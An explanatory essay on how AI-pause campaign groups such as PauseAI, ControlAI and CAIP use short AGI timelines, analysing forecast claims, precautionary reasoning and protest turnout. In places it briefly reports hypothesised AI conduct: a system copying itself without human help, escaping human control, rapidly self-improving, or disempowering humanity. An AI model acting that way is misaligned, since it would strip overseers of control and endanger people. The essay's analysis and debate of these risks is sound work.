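# Short AGI timelines as a campaign argument for pausing or regulating AI

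## The campaign groups and what they ask for

Since 2023 several campaign groups have asked the public and lawmakers to halt or regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence. One of their reasons is that AI as capable as people may be only years, or even months, away. PauseAI, for example, is an international movement, mostly of volunteers, that wants governments to stop companies from training the most powerful AI systems. Its undated web page *Timelines to AGI* lists a few forecasts, admits that prediction is very difficult and that past expert predictions about AI were too optimistic, and then advises readers to "act as if AGI could be developed in the next few months". PauseAI gives this advice as a precaution rather than a forecast, because with human extinction at stake it would rather prepare too early than too late.

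AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Forecasters define it differently, so a predicted date means little without the definition behind it. One forecast on PauseAI's list, from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, is for "weak AGI". This means roughly a single system that can pass for human in a text conversation, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. A system could do all of this and still be useless in most office jobs. Superintelligence, which campaigners often shorten to ASI, is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

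A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach one of these levels, properly expressed as probabilities spread over many years. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, gave a range of 2028 to 2043 with 90 per cent confidence, leaving a 10 per cent chance that the true date falls outside it. The median is the year by which a forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached the level. PauseAI gives the Metaculus median for weak AGI as 2027. Someone with that median thinks it just as likely that 2027 will end without AGI. A median of 2040 is also consistent with a 10 per cent chance of AGI within three years.

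In this debate, a pause means halting the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers meet stated safety conditions. Companies could keep running their existing models, and work on specialised AI, such as systems for drug discovery, could continue.

A timeline, which an investor could also use to decide which shares to buy, becomes a mobilizing claim when somebody offers it as a reason to join, sign, donate or legislate now. In a fundraising post from the summer of 2026, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes called the building of such a movement "likely decisive to humanity's survival past the next few years" and asked readers for money on that basis. Supporters also make the claim. After a march that PauseAI's British branch held in London in November 2026, Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*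 quoted a 33-year-old marcher named Chris, who said experts were warning that AI might pass straight through AGI to superintelligence within a year or two. Chris was not a spokesman for PauseAI, and his date is not the group's position.

### Three public statements

The groups rely heavily on three short texts that well-known scientists and executives have signed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies and gives grants to campaigners, published the first and last.

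The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* appeared on 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. They described current systems as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" but gave no year for AGI.

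On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It gives no timeline and proposes no policy. Its force comes from its signatories, who include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs lawmakers, uses the statement constantly. Its leaders complain in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) that nobody has since persuaded all the chief executives to sign anything as candid.

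FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". About a month later it had more than 100,000 signatures, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. Of the campaign texts discussed here, the statement comes closest to giving a date for superintelligence, since its preamble notes that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building it "in the coming decade". FLI reports this goal but does not endorse it as a forecast.

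None of the three gives a date for AGI as the signatories' own view. A campaigner can cite them as evidence that eminent people take the danger seriously, but evidence that the danger is close has to come from forecasting sites, individual scientists or company heads' statements to the press.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 and took its name from the letter published two months earlier. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) recounts that only a handful of people attended the first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

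PauseAI asks governments for an international treaty that would stop anyone from training the strongest general-purpose systems "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. In September 2025 it removed the word "temporary" from this demand, because some readers had taken it as a prediction that researchers would solve the safety problem fairly soon. The pause would therefore last until those conditions are met, and the demand does not depend on when AGI arrives. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quotes a shorter version from Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK: "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI."

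Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, who wrote the 2026 fundraising post, treat the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would support a better one. But they think a movement cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies and needs one demand that it can state and defend. PauseAI addresses the general public, and tries to reach politicians mostly through the public. It wants to create what da Rui and Fournes call a constituency, an organised group of voters whose concern politicians can see and count. Its national groups also start from more immediate worries to reach people who have never thought about extinction. One campaign in 2026 was titled "AI is not just coming for your job".

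For its first two and a half years, PauseAI was a loose network that ran on a chat server, with about twenty people in its leadership. PauseAI states that it has had a legal body, a Dutch foundation with an unpaid board, since February 2024. In December 2025 a small paid team under Fournes took over running PauseAI, and Meindertsma moved to the board. It is now a federation of more than fifteen national groups. Each adopts the same mission statement, public positions and code of conduct, but otherwise decides for itself what to do. The groups use the PauseAI brand under a licence that the central team can revoke. The central team wanted that power because it feared that a fast-growing movement might drift into general hostility to AI or attract people who favour violence.

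PauseAI's size depends on whether one counts members, volunteer applications or sign-ups. It reported just over 600 members in September 2025. By mid-2026 about two hundred people a month were applying to volunteer, and the French group had its own paid staff and more than a hundred paying members. Foot wrote in a local London newspaper that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days in September 2026. Signing up is presumably a much lighter commitment than membership.

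PauseAI has a small budget. It spent less than $600,000 between its founding and the middle of 2026, and FLI is its largest single funder. Da Rui and Fournes estimate that it needs $300,000 a year just to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. When they wrote, PauseAI had enough money to last until October 2026.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with a small staff. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, founded it and runs it from Berkeley, California. It also demands a pause, and it trains volunteers to lobby their own representatives in person. It reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant for public campaigning on the idea that nobody should build powerful AI before learning how to keep it safe.

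The international group, PauseAI, has cut ties with Elmore's PauseAI US. Its announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, sets down the principle that PauseAI does not attack people's character. Elmore is well known for harsh public judgments of people who work at AI companies. Stop AI is a separate group that two former PauseAI activists started in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown them out because they wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI forbids.

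### ControlAI

ControlAI seeks an international ban on developing superintelligence. This demand is formally narrower than PauseAI's, since it covers only AI far beyond human ability, but the practical difference is smaller because nobody knows exactly which training run would produce such a system. Miotti and colleagues accept that a ban would at least mean considerably slowing the improvement of general-purpose AI, and that countries that joined would give up economic and military advantages.

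ControlAI meets lawmakers one at a time, tells them plainly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asks them to support a campaign statement in public. Miotti and colleagues think the main obstacle is that most politicians have never heard the argument. The group also tries to reach the public through advertising, videos made with popular online presenters, and web tools for writing to a representative. Unlike PauseAI, it refuses to campaign on any AI harm other than extinction. Its leaders argue that a vague dislike of the technology would produce vague laws that would not restrict the development of superintelligence.

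The statement that British lawmakers sign is milder than a call for a ban. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reproduces it in full. The signatories first echo the extinction statement of May 2023, then praise specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. The statement does not contain the word "ban" or give a year. A member of parliament who expects superintelligence in 2060 could sign it in good faith, so the signatures are weak evidence of what the signatories think about timelines.

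ControlAI had fewer than fifteen staff in March 2026, according to its chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), and worked in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. About three of them dealt with the British parliament. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 addresses, a quarter of them British and the rest American, according to lgonza, a member of a volunteer community that collaborates with ControlAI.

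The funding figure ControlAI has publicised is a target. In an appeal to donors, Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give them roughly a 10 per cent chance of securing the ban within the next few years, and that good odds, which they put at about 30 per cent, would take something like $500 million. These are the group's own guesses, but they show that its budget ambitions are much larger than PauseAI's. Like ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California drafts policy proposals and testifies to legislators. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

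### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress from June 2023 to May 2025, and asked for a good deal less than the other groups. Its main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it first published in April 2024 and rewrote a year later to appeal more to Republicans. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI would have to submit to private safety audits. A small new federal office would check the audits and could block the release of a system when an audit did not satisfy it. The bill also included:

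- security rules and customer checks for the largest data centres, and a duty on wholesalers of AI chips to report big sales
- liability for developers whose systems contribute to a catastrophe
- emergency powers for the government to act against an AI system that was escaping human control

In May 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, wrote, "We're not advocating for a pause on AI development." He thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce one, but he saw no way for CAIP to bring that about. He did want the government to be able to order a pause. He pointed out that it had no list of the country's data centres and too few experts to say which systems a moratorium should cover. He said fixing this would take at least several months, and if officials began only once they had decided to stop AI development,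 "it might be too late". His argument requires only the possibility that dangerous AI could arrive before the government has made these preparations, not a forecast of when it will arrive.

CAIP's audience was the few hundred congressional staff who handle AI policy, most of whom it tried to meet about once a quarter. Its tax status allowed it to campaign for particular laws, which ordinary American charities can do only within tight limits, and for candidates, which they cannot do at all. It began with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, and reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025. By then it needed at least $1.6 million a year, more than two and a half times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 many of the funders CAIP had counted on gave nothing. Some never replied,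 while others saw better uses for their money or no longer thought politics an effective way to make AI safer. When Green-Lowe made his appeal, CAIP had about $150,000, enough to keep its staff until the end of the month.

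## The forms the claim takes

Green-Lowe's case for preparing early depended only on the possibility that dangerous AI would arrive before the government was ready. Other campaigners go further, or seem to. Their claim that AGI or superintelligence is near takes five main forms, and a different observation would disprove each one.

A dated forecast names a year, and campaign groups rarely make one outright. ControlAI comes close in *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, where it warns that "superintelligence could arrive before 2030". Because it says "could", the warning would not be proved wrong if 2030 began without superintelligence. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a bolder forecast, quoted in ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?*. He expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no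 later than 2030", so he will have been wrong if no such systems exist when 2031 begins.

A small-chance claim holds that a very early arrival is unlikely but likely enough to act on. PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* ends with one, an appeal to act on "the small chance that we could be months away". A few months without AGI do not refute this claim, because anyone who believed it expected them. If the chance of arrival were 10 per cent every year, the chance of going 22 years without AGI would be about one in ten, and it would take 29 years to fall below one in twenty.

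A forecaster's record on other questions might be quicker to check, but it reveals little about their accuracy on small probabilities, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor show in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event with one who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better, one would need about a hundred million predictions under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. For a floor of 10 per cent, their formula gives roughly ten thousand and a million respectively, which is still more predictions than most people make in a lifetime.

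A threshold claim ties the warning to what AI can do rather than to a date. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, puts the danger point where AI systems become "better than top human engineers at improving their own capabilities". She fears that such systems would then improve themselves very fast. Her claim would be wrong if AI passed that point and no such acceleration followed. The passage of time alone cannot disprove it, but testing it requires knowing when AI has passed the threshold, and she concedes that "we could easily cross the threshold without realising". To gauge how close AI is, she cites a comparison of AI models with more than 50 human experts on AI research tasks, published by the evaluator METR in November 2024. The models did better than the experts when both had two hours, but worse when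 both had eight. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei was writing by September 2026 that AI systems across the industry were already getting better at building their successors. AI can speed up AI research well before it outdoes the best engineers, so his remark does not settle whether any system has passed Hastings-Woodhouse's threshold.

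Lawmakers need this form because a ban has to define what it bans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, gives two definitions and no date. One covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most people call AGI. The other covers AI that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which inspectors could not safely test by having the AI attempt it.

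Campaigners most often borrow a forecast from somebody else. ControlAI tells its readers that "many experts now believe superintelligent AI could arrive within just a few years". To refute this, a critic would have to show that few experts believe it, which can be checked today without settling whether the experts are right. The claim can also be true even if experts disagree widely. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that people inside the AI companies commonly expect superintelligence in two or three years, while the median guess among machine-learning researchers in general is a couple of decades.

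Quotations that accompany calls to halt AI do not always match the claim they are meant to support. When the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, Fortune (2025) ran it with a comment from Yoshua Bengio that AI "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years". That describes something like AGI, but the statement asks for a ban on AI far beyond it. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the appeal for an American protest on 20 October 2026, displays seven quotations from senators and from present and former AI company staff, including two chief executives. All express alarm, but only one gives a timeframe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI kills everyone "within the next decade". A month later, the headline of Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls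 to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) tied those calls to a warning from the head of Meta that "Superintelligence Is Arriving". Company heads are less reliable as sources because they have products and shares to sell, but a campaigner can answer that they are not exaggerating to get themselves regulated.

The last form of the claim gives no date. It holds that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so it could be soon. Hastings-Woodhouse also makes this claim, writing that "no one really knows" and that people should act on the assumption that very powerful AI could come soon. The claim is hard to refute mainly because it rules out so little, and AGI could arrive early or late without contradicting it. A critic would have to show that somebody does know, for example by identifying a missing ingredient that must take decades to develop.

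### PauseAI's two pages

PauseAI's urgency page uses most of these forms within a few screens of text. The page is undated, but it calls Claude 3 Anthropic's latest model, which places it in the spring of 2024. PauseAI's website index summarizes the page as an argument that superintelligence has "a small but realistic chance" of being very near. The page ends on that small chance, but most of it is considerably less cautious.

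AI models need chips, data and algorithms. All three are improving quickly, and PauseAI argues that the improvements multiply one another. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on 10,000 specialised chips. Meta had announced that it would have 600,000, each about ten times as fast, which would provide about 600 times the raw computing power if Meta used them all on a single model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about twenty times as much text as GPT-3. A new model design called Mamba ran five times faster than the usual one, and better prompting and agent software improved the performance of existing models. PauseAI concluded that scaling up alone might bring dangerous capabilities "in a year or two", and that the other improvements could bring them sooner.

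All of these figures measure what goes into a model or how fast it runs. Six hundred times the computing power need not make a model six hundred times as capable, or even twice as capable at the things that matter, and PauseAI doesn't say how much capability a given increase in computing power produces. The growth figures make rapid progress plausible, but they can't be used to determine whether reaching superintelligence will take one year or fifteen.

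PauseAI claims, "We already have (weak) AGI." It is referring to a Metaculus forecasting question that defines weak AGI by four tests, two of which GPT-4 had passed. GPT-4 scored 94.4 per cent on a set of language puzzles where the question required 90, and 93 per cent in reading and 89 in mathematics on the SAT, an American school exam, where it required 75. It had not passed for human in conversation, which PauseAI attributed to OpenAI training it not to mislead people. Nor had it finished the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, though PauseAI thought it might with a clever set-up. Although these two tests remained unpassed, PauseAI declared that the forecasters, who had once expected weak AGI in about 35 years, had been "off by a factor of 10" because it had taken three. On its timelines page, however, PauseAI lists the same milestone as having even odds of arriving by 2027.

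The two pages also contradict each other about which way experts tend to err. On the urgency page, PauseAI says that experts expect advances too late. Its example is that AI researchers in 2022 expected to wait 17 years for an AI that could write a New York Times bestseller, but in 2023 a professor from China won a writing contest with a book written by an AI, though a contest is an easier test than a bestseller list. PauseAI gives four reasons why people underestimate AI: the news is hard to keep up with, critics keep changing the standard AI has to meet, people like to feel special, and the human mind is bad at exponential growth. These reasons could explain a habit of underestimating AI, but they don't show that the habit exists, and on the timelines page PauseAI says that past experts expected AI too early.

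PauseAI then describes the "Ilya threshold", the point at which an AI becomes better at AI research than someone like Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Such an AI could probably improve itself, either because its makers told it to or because being smarter would help with whatever else it was trying to do. Each round of improvement might take weeks, as training GPT-3 did, or minutes if the AI found a better way of running the model it already had. PauseAI says nobody can predict when AI will reach this threshold. This is the strongest part of the page because it names a specific ability and explains why that ability would be dangerous, without relying on the count of chips.

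PauseAI cites two estimates from other people to support its call for a pause "right now". Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 30 per cent chance that Claude 3 could copy itself without human help, given some extra training and clever prompting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a 15 per cent chance of AGI in 2024. AGI did not arrive that year, which was the outcome he had thought more likely.

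The timelines page is much shorter and more careful, but it advises acting as if AGI were months off, and its forecasts give that advice very little support. Besides the Metaculus median and Bengio's range, it lists a range of 2028 to 2053 from Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had earlier expected to wait until at least 2070. If the 10 per cent probability outside Bengio's range is split evenly, about 5 per cent falls before 2028, and only part of that can fall in "the next few months". If experts have also tended to expect AI too early, the usual correction would be to make the dates later. The advice therefore rests on an argument about risk.

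### MIRI's doubts about dating

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is at least as alarmed as PauseAI but much warier of trend lines. Its *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* opens with Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and helped build the first aeroplane two years later. By contrast, people have been predicting for half a century that fusion power is twenty years away. MIRI concludes that scientists are much better at judging whether a technology is possible than at predicting when it will arrive.

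MIRI objects specifically to using the growth of computing power to predict when AGI will arrive. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves showing how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power increase. MIRI replies that a model's error reveals little about what it can do in practice, and that nobody knows how much computing power corresponds to human-level intelligence. Marking a point on the curve as "human" therefore mixes data with guesswork. The objection applies directly to the chip figures on PauseAI's page.

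MIRI bases its own expectation on a looser reading of the record. Twenty years ago, sceptics listed things AI could not do, such as recognising images, translating, programming and playing Go. AI now does all of them, and MIRI thinks the remaining gap between today's systems and superintelligence consists "mostly of intangibles". It also expects sudden jumps. Chimpanzees and people have similar brains and are separated by only a few million years of evolution, yet only people build cities. If today's methods stall, tens of thousands of well-funded researchers will look for others. Eliezer Yudkowsky guesses that between zero and two more inventions as important as the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, would be enough. MIRI admits it has no formal method for predicting a year from any of this.

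MIRI makes a weak but falsifiable forecast. It would not be surprised by superintelligence in two years or in five, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. MIRI gives company heads' predictions little weight, because "labs can always hype their product". It gives more weight to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic, who said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". LeCun immediately added that it could take much longer, and that in AI it almost always does.

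The part of the note most useful to campaigners is MIRI's expectation that the timing will stay unclear until superintelligence is imminent or already exists. If MIRI is right, a government that waits for better forecasts will wait too long. A sceptic can accept this and still point out that the argument is convenient for campaigners, since they would never have to soften their position, however many years of slow progress went by.

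### The precautionary argument

Both organisations ultimately argue that governments should act now because the harm would be extreme, the chance of it in the near term is not negligible, and action after the AI arrives would be too late.

The argument depends on how soon AGI will arrive and on how likely it is to cause human extinction. Forecasts of that likelihood vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and practised forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

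"Not negligible" is the vaguest phrase in the argument, and PauseAI never gives it a number of its own. Whether a risk is negligible depends on the drawbacks of the precaution against it. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives in the period in question, *q* the chance that it then kills everyone, and *r* the share of that danger which the precaution would remove. The precaution reduces the risk of extinction by *p* × *q* × *r*, and it is worth taking if that benefit outweighs its drawbacks. If a sceptic puts *p* at 10 per cent, *q* at 10 per cent and *r* at 5 per cent, the reduction is one in 2,000, or an average of four million lives saved among the eight billion people alive. Someone who doubts every step could therefore still find a precaution with very large drawbacks worth taking.

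Narayanan and Kapoor object to the method for this reason. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent risk justifies drastic measures, but nobody can reliably distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.01 per cent risk. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to provide a rate, and no theory lets us estimate the risk as physics does for asteroids. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that he exists. They also argue that a democratic government must explain to people why it is restricting their freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't count as an explanation.

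The comparison with Pascal seems unfair to somebody who believes in a 10 per cent chance, which is about the chance of rolling a total of five with two dice, but fair to anyone who would demand the same policy at one in a million. A reader of the essay also replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Their claim about restriction matters more than the size of *p*. If they are right, *r* is negative for a pause, and a pause does harm however near AGI may be, but if they are wrong, even quite a small chance is enough to justify one.

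The premise that later action would be too late depends on how quickly superintelligence follows AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that AI could go from matching people at AI research to vastly surpassing them in less than a year. Training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company that had just trained an automated researcher could immediately run many copies. But she also cites Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks a gradual build-up is more likely, which might give people time to step in. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives two reasons to expect a gap between AGI and superintelligence. Training data makes it easier to improve within the human range than beyond it, and AI abilities are so uneven that a system may beat experts in a contest but still lack a skill that a genius needs.

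In a gap of a few years, officials could inspect data centres or order a halt, provided they had prepared, which was Green-Lowe's point. They could hardly negotiate a treaty from scratch. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar distinction, arguing that agreements to share power after AGI and repairs to slow institutions are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. So the premise is sound for slow measures, even if Christiano is right about the pace.

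The conclusion, "act now", does not specify a policy. PauseAI proposes a pause, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that are "helpful even if the risk is negligible". Choosing between them requires comparing their drawbacks, because the three premises support either one. A pause could delay medical cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived only a few years later. PauseAI would let specialised medical AI continue, which would reduce the delay by an unknown amount. Amodei now wants the companies to slow down anyway, because AI has been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer of 2026.

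Acting as if AGI were months away also has drawbacks for the people who do it. Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026) describes Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become a PauseAI activist. He may not have had a particular date in mind, but someone who quit because of a 10 per cent chance of AGI within the year would have a 90 per cent chance of ending the year with neither AGI nor a doctorate. Taken literally, PauseAI's advice would rule out long training, slow research and most building of institutions. PauseAI doesn't follow it literally, since it has set up a legal foundation and a federation of national groups and plans budgets a year ahead. The sensible reading is to prepare for the possibility of AGI within months and also for the likelier possibility that it takes years.

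### Ten per cent or fifty?

If a small chance is reason enough to act, the median is arguably the wrong date to publicise. Colbourn (2022), in *AGI x-risk timelines*, proposed that forecasters lead with the year by which they see a 10 per cent chance of AGI, and treat that year as the deadline for making it safe. He called a 10 per cent chance within ten years "crunch time". Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argued that if astronomers saw a 10 per cent chance of aliens landing in the next 10 to 15 years, humanity would be doing a lot more than it was doing about AI.

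In January 2026 Colbourn published an updated version with a much closer deadline. He used a page that combines several forecasting sites' estimates of when AGI will arrive and gives a range with 80 per cent confidence. The range began in 2027, which left roughly a 10 per cent chance that AGI would arrive earlier, so the 10 per cent year was 2026. He allowed that other forecasts put it a year later but thought this made little difference. He now wanted a global treaty banning superintelligence by the deadline, rather than the research on making AI safe that he had wanted in 2022.

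The same forecast can be stated as a probability or as a date, and a reader would probably take the two versions for the views of opposing camps. Suppose somebody believes that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is then 0.9ⁿ. The chance that it has arrived is therefore 41 per cent after five years and 65 per cent after ten, and it reaches 50 per cent after about 6.6 years. In January 2026 this person could have announced either "a one-in-ten chance of AGI this year" or "AGI expected around the middle of 2032".

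Somebody who believes AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year could print the 10 per cent headline every January until it came, and there is a 35 per cent chance that the headline would run for ten years without AGI. Each headline would have been honest, but readers who remember only the words "AGI this year" may not think so. Reporting the median instead hides the early risk, which is the part that matters to somebody deciding how soon to prepare.

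Commenters in 2022 mostly attacked Colbourn's evidence. He had claimed an "increasingly broad consensus" behind his estimate of 10 per cent within ten years, and a reader asked for evidence of it. He cited Holden Karnofsky, an influential funder and writer on AI risk, who had estimated more than 10 per cent within 14 years. The reader replied that one person's estimate for 14 years did not prove a consensus about ten. Somebody involved in a 2019 survey of AI researchers then supplied a better figure, about 8 per cent by 2032, slightly below Colbourn's.

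The sharpest objection in 2026 was about definitions. Some of the forecasts in the combined estimate concern weak AGI or similar lists of tests, and a commenter argued that a company could train one model to pass those tests without making it dangerous or good at anything else. Colbourn replied that the forecasts' rules require a single system, that such a system would be good at much more, and that nobody had built the narrow kind. Both thought the ability to do AI research was the thing to forecast, but Colbourn said that by the time anyone could confirm that forecast, it might be too late to stop. He also added a missing step to his post, that AGI would speed up AI research and so lead to superintelligence. Most of the danger comes from that step, which the forecasts he cited do not measure.

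Narayanan and Kapoor had found the same weakness in another Metaculus question, on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had put the chance at 96 per cent. The question defines intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant very little for policy.

Other commenters rejected the estimate or the call for an immediate pause. One put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at far less than one in 10,000. Another thought that the chance of AGI in 2026 and the chance of doom if it came were both below 10 per cent, which makes the combined risk less than 1 per cent. A third accepted much of the worry but wanted to pause later, once AI had made safety research perhaps ten times faster, because a pause in 2026 would give up that help. Colbourn asked why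 he was confident that AI would speed up safety research before it took humanity past the point of no return. The commenter answered that current systems were already strong at coding and mathematics but posed little risk of extinction.

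## Whether urgency brings people in

A sound argument for acting now may still not persuade people to join a campaign. Campaigners who warn that AGI is near also rely on the psychological claim that the warning makes people more likely to join.

In theory, short timelines bring people into a campaign in three steps, the first of which is to make the danger personal. A 40-year-old who hears that AI may escape human control by 2100 will probably think of people who are not yet born, but if the year is 2030 she may think of her own job and children. Short timelines also raise the value of acting now. Someone who believes there are 30 years left loses a thirtieth of that time by waiting a year to join, while someone who believes there are two years left loses half. Short timelines help least with the last step, turning concern into attendance, because a frightened person may still not know which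 protest to go to or have any reason to think that going would help.

Warning that AGI is close could also keep people away. Someone who thinks a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and AGI is two years off may conclude that protesting is pointless. Others may panic, or stop reading about AI because it upsets them. Da Rui and Fournes count fatalism among the forces that keep AI companies racing, since people who think nobody can stop the race do not try. They don't blame short timelines for this fatalism, but a short timeline does leave less time to stop the race. Fournes is not much worried about panic, and argued in an online comment that getting people to "freak out as fast as possible" was the best way to lower the odds of extinction.

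A frightened person will presumably join the campaign if she thinks she can do something useful, and withdraw if she doesn't. Counting protesters can't show how many people do each, because those who withdraw don't attend protests.

### Attendance at protests

PauseAI's protests have grown since the first, in Brussels in May 2023, which drew a handful of people. Joseph Miller told Foot that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended the British branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. By early 2025 the branch's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026, and about 1,000 marched to Downing Street on 21 November.

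The last two figures are rough. For February, PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300". Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimated peak of 300, and also a count of 500 from Pull the Plug, a new group that co-organised the march with PauseAI. The 500 covers everyone who attended any part of the day, including a discussion afterwards. Miller has pointed out that people arrive late and leave early, and that the February crowd was too large to see all at once.

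*Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, says about 1,000 people joined the November march in London. Mills (2026) gives the same figure in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* and adds that PauseAI called the rally its largest to date. Neither report gives a source for the number. Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), a Turkish report of the same march, says only that "hundreds" took part.

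It is also unclear how many of the February marchers came for each group. Pull the Plug campaigns against the harms AI already does, and PauseAI UK thought the two groups had turned out in equal numbers. That would put PauseAI's share of the 300 marchers at 150, which Miller considered slightly too low because many people had come for both.

These differences greatly change the apparent growth rate. PauseAI UK has estimated, very roughly, that its attendance doubles every seven months. If attendance grew from 300 to 1,000 in the nearly nine months between the two marches, it doubled every five months. With PauseAI's own figure of 150 as the starting point, the doubling time is about three months, and with 500 it is almost nine.

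American turnout did not follow this pattern. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reported that hundreds marched in San Francisco in July from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) counted about two dozen protesters outside the technology conference in September, in the week after a warning about extinction spread online. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that about two dozen also came to OpenAI's offices for the national walkout on 20 October, although activists held rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses that day. Both small gatherings were on working days, which may explain much of the difference.

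### Why growth does not show the cause

The London numbers fit the theory that short timelines bring people in, but they would look much the same if the theory were false. Over the same three years, AI became far more capable and far more widely used, and newspapers covered it far more often. PauseAI also got better at organising. Miller said he had put little time into a disappointing protest in February 2025, and that turnout always depends on the work put into organising.

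The timing doesn't fit well with the theory that urgency brings people in. PauseAI was already warning in the spring of 2024 that superintelligence might be months away. About a year later, its British branch still had not drawn 50 people to a protest, but by the end of 2026 it had drawn 1,000. The warning barely changed over that time. It might have needed time to spread, or people might have started to believe it only when they saw better AI. In the second case, AI's progress caused at least part of the increase.

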